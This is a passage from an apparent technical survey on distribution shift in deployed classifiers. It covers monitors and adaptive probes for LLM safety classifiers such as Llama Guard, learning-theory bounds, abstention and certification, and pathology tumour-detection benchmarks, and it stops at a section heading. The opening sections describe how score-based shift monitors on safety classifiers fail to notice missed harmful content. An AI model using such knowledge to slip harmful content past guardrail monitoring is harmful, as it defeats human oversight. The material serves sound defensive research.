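The correct labels for live traffic usually arrive late or never, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed. Many monitoring tools track the classifier's scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one such tool on four safety classifiers. The tool compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from harmless traffic. For each possible score, it calculates what share of each group lies at or below that score, and raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a threshold. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest scores are, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage points.

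Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts of a different kind. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 tests. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came only after the change, and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay varied with the classifier and the kind of change. For reworded harmful prompts, it averaged 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a larger model from Google. The slowest combination, Meta's Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore), averaged 94.

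These results offer limited reassurance because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless. The monitor was detecting a sudden jump in the share of harmful prompts, which would have set it off even if the classifier had been working perfectly. If a classifier gives harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones, its scores barely change when harmful prompts become more common, and the monitor won't go off.

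Varied but harmless traffic can also trigger the monitor. When Leong replaced the uniform test traffic with a mixture that included conversations, computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. These figures understate the classifier's errors because, before testing the monitor, Leong removed the 62% of creative-writing prompts that DeBERTa had scored as unsafe.

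Leong also tried an automatic adjustment after each alarm. The classifier returned a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the correct one 90% of the time, and it abstained if the set contained both labels or neither. The adjustment gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. On reworded harmful prompts, it raised the share of sets with the correct label from 39.5% to 78.5% for DeBERTa, but only from 17.5% to 19% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard describes each prompt with 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts to compare, so the program that measured resemblance could separate old from new perfectly. As a result, no old example counted as similar to the new ones, and every old example got the same minimum weight.

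Monitoring the text itself has a similar weakness. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older online comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Their monitor of overall wording stayed well below its alarm level, even though identity attacks had become more common and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 percentage points. The monitor that detected this rise needed correct labels, which a live service might have to buy from human reviewers.

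Retraining on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong, raised sensitivity from 84.5% to 87.8%. A random selection with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised it to only 85.0%. However, Xin and colleagues report that the classifier missed fewer comments overall after retraining on the random selection, which is inconsistent with its lower sensitivity if both figures come from the same test comments. The advantage of choosing difficult examples is therefore uncertain.

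### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

The correct label can also change, which is called concept shift, when a company's rules differ from those used to label the classifier's training data. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers detected violations of this rule, which they had never learned, at a rate about 12 percentage points lower than violations of the rules they had learned.

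Sandoval and Topcu used probes to correct such errors. The probes estimate, from the classifier's internal state, the probability that its verdict is wrong under the company's rules. If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because errors in the first are always misses and errors in the second are always false alarms.

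The method increased agreement with the company's rules for all three classifiers on both datasets, and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had previously missed. The effect on false alarms varied. On one dataset, the share of harmless content that Llama Guard blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%, while for WildGuard it fell from 12.0% to 6.7%. A language model supplied the labels for both training and scoring, so the gains partly reflect agreement with that model's judgement.

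The same probes can also monitor traffic for changes. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then introduced them one at a time, each as a gradually rising share of Llama Guard's traffic. These categories mostly caused misses. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic and, on their schedule, roughly 400 items from it would have arrived. It also raised alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change. A simpler monitor of the classifier's scores, like Leong's, detected all 100 changes slightly later but raised no alarms in the 90 runs without a change.

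After an alarm, the system updated its probes with newly labelled examples. In 79 of 100 cases, the update met the required standard within the labelling budget, using a median of 600 labels. But only 44 of those 79 updates caught a larger share of unsafe content than the old probes. With as many labels as the dataset could provide, 87 updates met the standard. All of these changes were simulated, so the method's success rate on real traffic is unknown.

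Repeated updates created another problem. After each successful repair, the system added the new category to what it treated as normal traffic. In two of five longer simulations, a later category (fraud in one, material harm in the other) then triggered no alarm. Because the system requests labels only after an alarm, it could not check whether the classifier was missing the new content.

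## What can be proved about use on new data

No monitor that receives only unlabelled traffic can detect every change that matters. Suppose a fifth of the requests to a chatbot are questions about hacking tools. The company permitted these questions when it labelled the training data but has since banned them. If users keep sending the same requests, the monitor receives the same data as it would without the ban, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed therefore has only a 5% chance of detecting the ban.

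If the company bans hacking questions after the classifier is trained, that is a concept shift, and only fresh labels can reveal it. A classifier that lets every hacking question through makes no errors on them if they are still permitted, but is wrong on all of them if they are banned. Blocking some of them raises its error rate in the first case by as much as it lowers it in the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so in at least one case the classifier is wrong on at least half of these questions.

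The argument also works without concept shift if the training data never included the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points on a line. Suppose the training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all harmless, and the new inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. The training data are consistent with the new inputs being all harmless or all true cases. For any learning procedure, and any amount of training data and unlabelled new data, there is a labelling on which the procedure has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the new inputs wrong.

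*Learning to Test* (2026) proves a similar result for tests of whether a system will become unstable under new conditions. If a stable system and an unstable one behave identically wherever there are data, a test is no more likely to detect the instability than to raise a false alarm on the stable system. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the argument to shift detectors that adjust themselves without labels, and concludes that they too need some assumption to distinguish between situations that produce the same data.

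### A bound on error in the new setting

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It holds for every rule in a chosen class, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the inputs + λ

Developers can estimate the error in the old setting with an ordinary held-out test. The distance is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. λ is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single rule in the class achieves.

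Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of old inputs, the distance is 6 percentage points, and the best single rule is wrong on 1% of old inputs and 2% of new ones. The classifier and the best rule disagree on at most 5% of old inputs, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. The distance adds at most 6 points, so they disagree on at most 11% of new inputs. The best rule is wrong on 2% of new inputs, so the classifier is wrong on at most 13%, which is 4 + 6 + 3.

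Estimating the distance requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a program to tell old inputs from new ones, and a more accurate program indicates a larger distance. Estimating λ does require labels, because λ includes an error rate in the new setting. In the chatbot example, the requests are the same whether the company still permits hacking questions or has banned them, so the distance is zero in both cases and unlabelled requests cannot be used to tell which case applies. But λ can be zero if the company still permits the questions, and is at least 20% if it has banned them, because every rule is then wrong about each such question either before or after the ban.

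Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough alone, even without concept shift. They also examine the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with true cases below 0.7 and above 0.9 and harmless cases in between. Each available rule classifies inputs below some cut-off as true cases and those above it as harmless. The new inputs all lie above 0.9.

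Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, and the rule calls every new input harmless. With reweighting, only the training examples above 0.9 count, so the cut-off moves to 1 and the rule calls every new input a true case. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero if the labels above 0.9 are the same as in training, but raises it from zero to 100% if the new inputs are harmless. The training data and the unlabelled inputs are identical in both situations.

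For large networks the bound is often too loose to be useful. Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognition network, for example, could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones almost perfectly. That network and a rule that gives every image the same label would disagree on nearly all images from one hospital and almost none from the other, so the distance between the hospitals is close to 100% and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Yet the pneumonia network trained at NIH did clearly better than chance at Mount Sinai.

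### Abstaining where the rules disagree

A classifier that may abstain can have a guarantee that holds for any new inputs, even ones an opponent picked to fool it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a selective classifier, which abstains where rules that fit the training data disagree.

Suppose each input is a single measurement, and the true cases are those inside some unknown interval. The training data contain true cases from 2 to 5 and harmless cases at 1 and 7. Every interval that fits these data begins between 1 and 2 and ends between 5 and 7, so it includes 3 and leaves out 0.5. These intervals disagree only within those two ranges, so a classifier that abstains there makes no errors.

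This classifier also labels an input of 40 "harmless", although its training data included nothing close to 40. That label is safe only if the true cases form one interval. If a second group of true cases lies between 30 and 50, the classifier misses all of them and never abstains.

For more complicated classes, nobody can list all the rules that fit. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches for disagreements instead:

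1. It fits a rule to the labelled training examples.
2. It looks for another rule that agrees with the fitted rule on every training example but disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a set share of the new inputs, say 5%, it abstains wherever they disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs.
4. It stops when no rule disagrees on more than 5%.

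Each round removes more than 5% of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 20 rounds. When the search ends, at most 5% of the new inputs can have wrong answers, because the true rule also fits the training data. If the fitted rule gave more wrong answers than that, the search would have found the true rule and continued.

Rejectron has to examine the new inputs as a batch. An opponent who finds one input that fools a classifier can send it a thousand times. A method that looks at inputs one by one can't detect the repetition, but in a batch the copies stand out as a cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm, which chooses where to abstain without using labels, on handwritten letters. When the training data had only lower-case letters and the test data had both cases, the algorithm was highly accurate and abstained mostly on capitals.

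The general guarantee covers future inputs as well as the batch. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new inputs, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of new inputs and abstains on at most ε* of inputs like the old ones. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is by the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. The table applies the formula with δ = 5%.

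| VC dimension | Examples of each kind | New inputs answered wrongly, at most | Old-type inputs not answered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 1 million | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1 million | 22% | 11% |
| 1 million | 20 billion | 20% | 10% |

These are worst-case limits, and real errors may be far fewer. Halving a limit takes roughly four times as much data, versus about twice as much in ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can avoid needing this extra data.

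The theorem limits errors as a share of all new inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. A classifier that abstains on 90% of new inputs and gives wrong answers on another 3% meets a 3.1% limit, although 30% of its answers are wrong. The limit also counts misses and false alarms together. If 1% of inputs are true cases, a classifier could miss every one of them and still meet the limit. The theorem therefore does not rule out a severe systematic bias towards misses.

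The guarantee also doesn't keep abstention low in the new setting. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, the classifier may abstain on all of them. It abstains less on familiar kinds of input. If some types of patient are up to three times as common at a hospital as before, abstentions on those types make up at most three times the old abstention rate. With an old rate of 1.5%, that is at most 4.5% of all patients.

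The theorem assumes that labels follow the same rule in both settings and that some rule in the class fits them perfectly. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs in each setting, no method can in general reduce errors and abstentions together below the order of √η. If η is 1%, this limit is around 10%, ignoring constants.

Abstention can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of programs that infer gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs mostly showed light-skinned people. A selective classifier might abstain mostly on dark-skinned people. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise developers to collect more diverse data or not to use machine learning at all.

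### Certifying a whole deployment

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes a procedure that decides whether to abstain for the whole deployment rather than for each input. The procedure takes labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new setting, then either refuses or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error in that setting is at most ε. The certificate must be correct except with a small probability δ. To rule out procedures that always refuse, the definition also requires the procedure to return a classifier, except with probability δ, when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

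The training inputs must have a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, but the inputs in the new setting can have any distribution. In the basic version, one rule from the class labels every input correctly in both settings.

The number of samples needed to check that two distributions match in every respect can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each input. Klivans and colleagues check only the differences that could affect the rule. Suppose the inputs are points on a plane and the true cases lie on one side of a straight line through the centre. If the training data fix the line's direction to within one degree, only points in two narrow wedges along the line are in doubt. With Gaussian training inputs, the wedges contain about 1% of the points. The procedure issues a certificate if the wedges also contain few of the new points, and refuses if they contain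 many.

Another check compares the averages of the measurements, their squares and their products, up to some degree, between the training inputs and the new ones. If these averages match, the procedure fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages the check has compared. An error that is small on the training inputs therefore stays small on the new ones.

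The table shows some of the classes that these methods cover, where d is now the number of measurements.

| Rule | Training inputs | Order of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum compared with zero | Bell-shaped | A fixed power of d/ε |
| Weighted sum compared with any threshold | Gaussian | d to the power log(1/ε) |
| Several weighted sums, k in all, must each pass | Gaussian or random yes/no values | d to the power k⁶/ε² |
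| Decision tree of size s | Random yes/no values | d to the power log(s/ε) |

The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm was a weighted sum with a threshold, but hospital records are not Gaussian. Some of these running times are impractical. For example, with 20 measurements, two weighted sums and an allowed error of 10%, the running time in the third row is 20^6,400, ignoring constants.

Certification can also be much harder than learning. One natural example is the class of rules in which raising a measurement never cancels an alarm. For 100 yes/no measurements, the known learning methods take on the order of 2¹⁰ steps at a fixed accuracy, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while any certifying procedure needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰. If no rule fits perfectly, the certificate guarantees only that the error is at most a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no procedure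 can remove λ from this bound.

### Later extensions

The original definition lets a procedure refuse over any change, however small, which is a practical weakness. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must accept small changes. For some classes, *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives versions that accept a broad range of harmless changes. It also separates testing from training, so someone who downloads a large pretrained model could in principle test it before use.

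Rare true cases cause a further difficulty. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster procedures for combinations of weighted sums, provided that true cases and harmless cases each make up at least a share ε of the training data, where ε is the allowed error. The paper proves that a broad family of fast algorithms needs this condition even for a single weighted sum, because when one label is very rare, the training data contain too little information about where the boundary lies. A disease with 1% prevalence in the training data would not meet the condition for an allowed error of 5%.

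Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing a whole deployment is computationally no easier than abstaining on single inputs if the training data can have any distribution. Whenever the procedure refuses, it can distinguish training inputs from new ones slightly better than chance. The proof combines many of these weak distinctions to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the procedure issues a certificate. Others contain almost only new inputs, and the classifier abstains there. The rest contain almost no new inputs, so errors there add little to the total error on new data.

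This equivalence makes fast certification for arbitrary training data at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for weighted sums. Some assumption about the training data therefore seems necessary. For weighted sums, developers can avoid the obstacle if they can get labels before deployment for inputs they choose, for example by asking a doctor about invented patients.

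Other work extends both approaches. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial classifier, then filters the inputs to decide where to abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to programs that imitate an expert's actions and may face a changed environment. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient certifying procedures for broad classes of neural networks that predict a number. When the training inputs are bounded, these procedures are as fast as the best known methods for learning without shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for stronger guarantees when no rule fits the labels perfectly.

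### When a shift detector can be learned

A shift detector has a harder task than Rejectron in one respect, because it trains only on familiar inputs and must recognise kinds of unfamiliar input it has never seen. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this task learnable if, with enough training examples, the detector comes as close as desired to the best possible performance, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input appears. They prove that the task is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

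Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that ruling out overlap is not enough either, and they work out which further assumptions help.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable? | Can the number of examples needed be known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed width between them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
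| No overlap, and either kind has a smooth distribution | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs form a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more measurements | No |
| The same, with familiar inputs spread continuously | Yes | No |

Without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, unfamiliar inputs could lie between any two training examples, however close together, like the alternating points on the line. If the gap's width is known, a simple method can flag every input farther than that width from all training examples. This method never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take many examples. If the familiar range of each measurement is ten gap widths, six measurements give a million cells to cover.

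Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Their positive results for images apply when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. The results therefore give more support for using a detector in a chest X-ray system to reject a photograph of a dog than to flag an X-ray from another hospital as unfamiliar, although the X-ray is more likely to cause biased errors.

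Many detectors reduce each input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if different inputs can share a score, some other distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar one, so no test of those scores can detect the change. A detector that checks inputs one at a time also cannot detect prevalence shift, because each patient looks familiar even when far fewer of them are ill.

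### The distance from large networks

The theorems about abstention and certification apply poorly to large networks. A network's VC dimension can be enormous, and the last row of the Rejectron table shows how much data even a dimension of one million would require. Flexible networks that fit the same training data can also disagree about almost any unfamiliar input, so a classifier that abstained wherever they disagreed might rarely answer in a new setting.

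Rejectron also needs a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors. Finding that rule is intractable in general, even for simple classes, and training a neural network does not guarantee finding it. If the search finds no disagreement, one may still exist.

Certifying a small classifier on top of a pretrained model looks more promising, because the classifier can be a single weighted sum. But nobody has reason to think that the 4,096 numbers Llama Guard computes for each prompt are Gaussian. Comparing the products of every pair of these numbers would require about 8.4 million averages, and comparing the products of every four would require about 12 trillion.

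Labelling fresh cases from the new setting gives a much simpler guarantee that holds for a network of any size. With 1,000 randomly chosen and correctly labelled cases, the measured error rate is within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about the training data or the kind of shift, but the guarantee no longer holds if the setting changes again. Measuring how often the classifier misses positive cases takes more labels. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 cases include only about 10 positives. If the classifier catches 8 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Finding 100 positives by random sampling would mean labelling about 10,000 cases.

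## Tumour detection at a new hospital, with abstention

Existing theorems guarantee little about abstention in large neural networks, so researchers have to test how well it works. One common test uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Tumour tissue in a lymph node means the cancer has spread. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, and a widely used version of the collection consists of 455,954 small square patches cut from them, according to *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026). A network learns to sort the patches into tumour and normal.

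*WILDS* (2020) introduced this version as part of a set of tests for distribution shift. Developers train networks on patches from three hospitals, choose settings using patches from a fourth, and run the final test on patches from a fifth. About half of the patches show tumour. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different shades and use different scanners, so the shift between them is mainly covariate shift.

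A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 70.3% of those from the fifth hospital. Guessing would be right half the time, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Three training methods meant to make networks less sensitive to differences between hospitals did no better, with accuracies of 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%. Accuracy varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the ranking of the four methods is uncertain.

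*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduced the drop by training the same kind of network. Accuracy was 96.6% at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. The paper also notes that all the patches come from only 50 slides, so there is much less independent evidence about each hospital than the number of patches suggests.

### Newer pathology models

As with X-rays, developers now usually start from a large pretrained model. One such model, Phikon, was trained on about 40 million pathology images. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, fitted three classifiers to Phikon's embeddings and trained two networks directly on the images. Two of the Phikon classifiers were Gaussian processes, which classify a new patch by its similarity to training patches and average over many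 rules that fit the data. One sampled those rules, and the other used a faster approximation.

The table gives results at the fifth hospital, with a threshold of 50%. Half of the test patches show tumour, so the accuracy and the miss rate together determine the false alarm rate in the fourth column.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Tumour patches missed | Normal patches flagged (calculated) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
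| Phikon, sampled Gaussian process | 97.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.992 |
| Phikon, approximate Gaussian process | 84.8% | 30.4% | about 0% | 0.994 |
| Phikon, small network | 81.1% | 37.7% | 0.1% | 0.956 |
| U-Net, trained on images | 81.7% | 21.7% | 14.9% | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer, trained on images | 54.8% | 79.8% | 10.6% | 0.651 |

The best accuracy of 97.3% suggests that the fifth hospital's patches are not especially hard to classify, so most of the drop in *WILDS* probably came from the shift.

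Nearly all the errors of the approximate Gaussian process and the small network were missed tumours. The approximate process had the highest AUROC in the table, so it ranked patches very well, but it gave many tumour patches a probability below 50%. A lower threshold would have caught most of them with few false alarms, but choosing it would have required labelled patches from the new hospital.

The change of hospital may not explain all of the bias. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the training hospitals, and the same two kinds of classifier missed 17.7% and 23.4% of tumour patches in a different lymph-node collection. They also tested classifiers on individual patches rather than whole patients. A pathologist might still find a large tumour if a classifier missed a third of its patches, but a tumour that fills only a few patches could go unnoticed.

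A hospital that is difficult for one model can be easy for another. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, which was trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images but not on Camelyon17. The model compares each patch with a short description of tumour and one of normal tissue. Its AUROC was about 0.25 lower at the fourth hospital than at the first three, but slightly higher at the fifth, where the *WILDS* network had performed badly.

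Pathology models still encode the hospital, as the X-ray models do. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how strongly cancer type and hospital determined which 50 images had the embeddings closest to each image's own. Cancer type mattered more in only one model, Virchow2. A summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models in that study. When a model misclassified an image, it tended to confuse it with others from the same hospital. A second study in the summary found none of 20 models fully robust, even after researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the embeddings for hospital differences.

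*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models, including Phikon, and used images from 34 medical centres to measure how much more strongly the models' embeddings reflect tissue type than the centre an image came from.

### Accuracy and coverage

A classifier that can abstain needs a measure of its confidence. This is usually the probability it assigns to its own answer, so a patch with a 2% tumour probability counts as normal with 98% confidence. Developers rank the patches by confidence, let the classifier label those at the top and pass the rest to a pathologist. They plot accuracy on the labelled patches against coverage, the share of patches the classifier labels. If answers with higher confidence are more likely to be correct, accuracy rises as coverage falls.

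A perfect ranking would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without abstention is a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

*WILDS* reports an accuracy of 70.3%. If the network ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it could answer 70.3% of patches without error by abstaining on the rest. If it answered 90% of patches, its accuracy would be 78.1%. With a random ranking, accuracy would stay at 70.3% however often the network abstained.

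In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove that the gap between real curves and this ideal is at most the sum of five parts, each with a different cause.

| Cause of the gap | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | Experts disagree about a patch | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| A classifier that is too simple | A straight boundary where the true one is curved | A more flexible network |
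| Poor ranking | A wrong answer at 99% confidence, a right one at 80% | Better measures of confidence |
| Chance | A small test set | More test cases |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Slides from a new hospital | Training methods designed for the shift |

To see the effect of shift, they trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, then tilted, rotated or moved them. They also tested networks on photographs with increasing artificial damage, such as blur. In both cases the gap widened as the shift grew. Abstention therefore worked worst where the classifiers made the most errors, because many wrong answers had high confidence. The fifth hospital in Camelyon17 also contributed to the gap, but it provides only one amount of shift, so it cannot confirm the trend.

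These curves weight missed tumours and false alarms equally, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their analysis would need to be extended to weight the two errors differently. This matters for a classifier like the approximate Gaussian process, whose errors were nearly all missed tumours. Its accuracy on the patches it answered could look good even if almost all the remaining errors were missed tumours.

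### Why rescaling confidence does not help

Networks are often overconfident, and the standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, a case with a raw score of 4 gets a probability of 98%, and a case with a raw score of 2 gets 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers these probabilities to 88% and 73%, which may be closer to how often the network is right. But scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so the classifier answers the same cases at any given coverage and makes the same mistakes.

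With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on photographs of 100 kinds of object, using three networks of different sizes. It consistently improved calibration but hardly changed the gap to the ideal curve. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Networks that start from different random values often disagree about difficult cases, so averaging lowers confidence in those cases and changes the ranking.

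Temperature scaling also cannot correct a bias towards misses, because it can move a tumour patch's probability from 40% towards or away from 50%, but never past it. Correcting the bias would require shifting all scores in one direction, as Godau and colleagues' correction for prevalence does.

### Detecting unfamiliar slides

If the classifier's confidence is unreliable at a new hospital, a shift detector might flag inputs on which the classifier should abstain but doesn't. Many detectors flag an input if the classifier's internal features for it are far from those seen in training. Others flag an input if the classifier gives the possible labels similar scores.

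Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise both approaches in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An input can come from a different source without having unusual features or an uncertain label. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat, because it never had to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane. Conversely, a photograph from the training source can have an uncertain label because it shows several objects.

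They found both problems in their experiments. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A detector based on feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped. They also tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 networks trained on a large photograph collection. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, these detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

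Larger models reduced the problem only slowly. Even the largest, pretrained on images from across the internet, gave some unfamiliar images features that Li and colleagues could not distinguish from those of familiar images, despite training a program on labelled examples of both.

A detector can also recognise a new source correctly without indicating whether the classifier works there. Guan and Zhou applied four measures of shift to batches of 5,000 Camelyon17 patches, and all four clearly distinguished both new hospitals from the first three. On two measures, the shift at each new hospital was about 25 times the normal variation between batches. On another, it was about 130 times at the fourth hospital and about 270 times at the fifth. PathGen-CLIP had lost much of its accuracy at the fourth hospital but none at the fifth, even though the shift there was larger by that measure.

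Guan and Zhou nevertheless recommend using detectors. A detector needs no labels and can alert a hospital early that its images have changed, for example after it buys a new scanner, so that staff can investigate whether the change matters. Guan and Zhou's detectors had an easier task than those that Li and colleagues criticise, because a difference that is invisible in any one patch can show up across thousands. Batch detectors are therefore useful for deciding when to check a classifier, but not for deciding which patches it should classify.

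Guan and Zhou add a second check to judge whether a shift is harmful. It measures the model's confidence as the average distance of its tumour probabilities from 50%. Confidence fell in every batch from the fourth hospital and rose in every batch from the fifth, matching the changes in AUROC. However, the batches came from only two hospitals, so this amounts to two independent successes. The check would also miss a classifier that was confidently wrong. The approximate Gaussian process at the fifth hospital gave most patches probabilities near 0 or 1, yet it missed 30.4% of tumour patches.

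Li and colleagues argue that developers may want a model to classify images from another hospital correctly, rather than only flag them as different. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

### Certificates for the answered cases

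Developers can also choose the confidence threshold with a guarantee. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study a method that starts with a target, such as at least 90% of answers being right. It uses freshly labelled cases to test a strict threshold first, then lower ones in turn. For a 90% target, a threshold passes if a classifier with exactly 10% wrong answers would be unlikely to make as few errors as were observed. The method keeps the last threshold that passed before the first failure. If none passes, the system abstains on every case.

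29 right answers in a row are enough to certify with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 10%, because a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time would have only a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of getting all 29 right.

The certificate applies only if later cases resemble the labelled ones. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a program that sorts text requests to a digital assistant rather than tumour slides. The program was supposed to abstain on out-of-scope requests, which the assistant had no function for. When the share of these requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the program's answers under the old thresholds were right, compared with a target of 90%.

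Prevalence shift alone can produce a fall of that size. Suppose 6.25% of requests are out of scope at first, 95% of answers are correct, and all the errors are answers to out-of-scope requests. If the out-of-scope share rises to 30%, errors become 4.8 times as common and correct answers fall by about a quarter, so about 75% of answers are correct.

The researchers tried to fix the thresholds by matching the labelled cases to the new mix of requests. They also simulated a concept shift, in which some confident answers that had been right became wrong, and tried to correct for it by collecting new labels.

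| Change | Repair | Answers that were right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Match the known new mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Match an estimate of the new mix | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

With both repairs that met the target, the assistant answered only about half of requests. With the estimated mix, it answered more, but too many of its answers were wrong.

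Monitoring was too slow to protect users from small concept shifts. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. A shift of that size adds two or three errors to every 100 labelled answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance until enough errors accumulate. By then, users would already have received many wrong answers.

### Groups that abstention can harm

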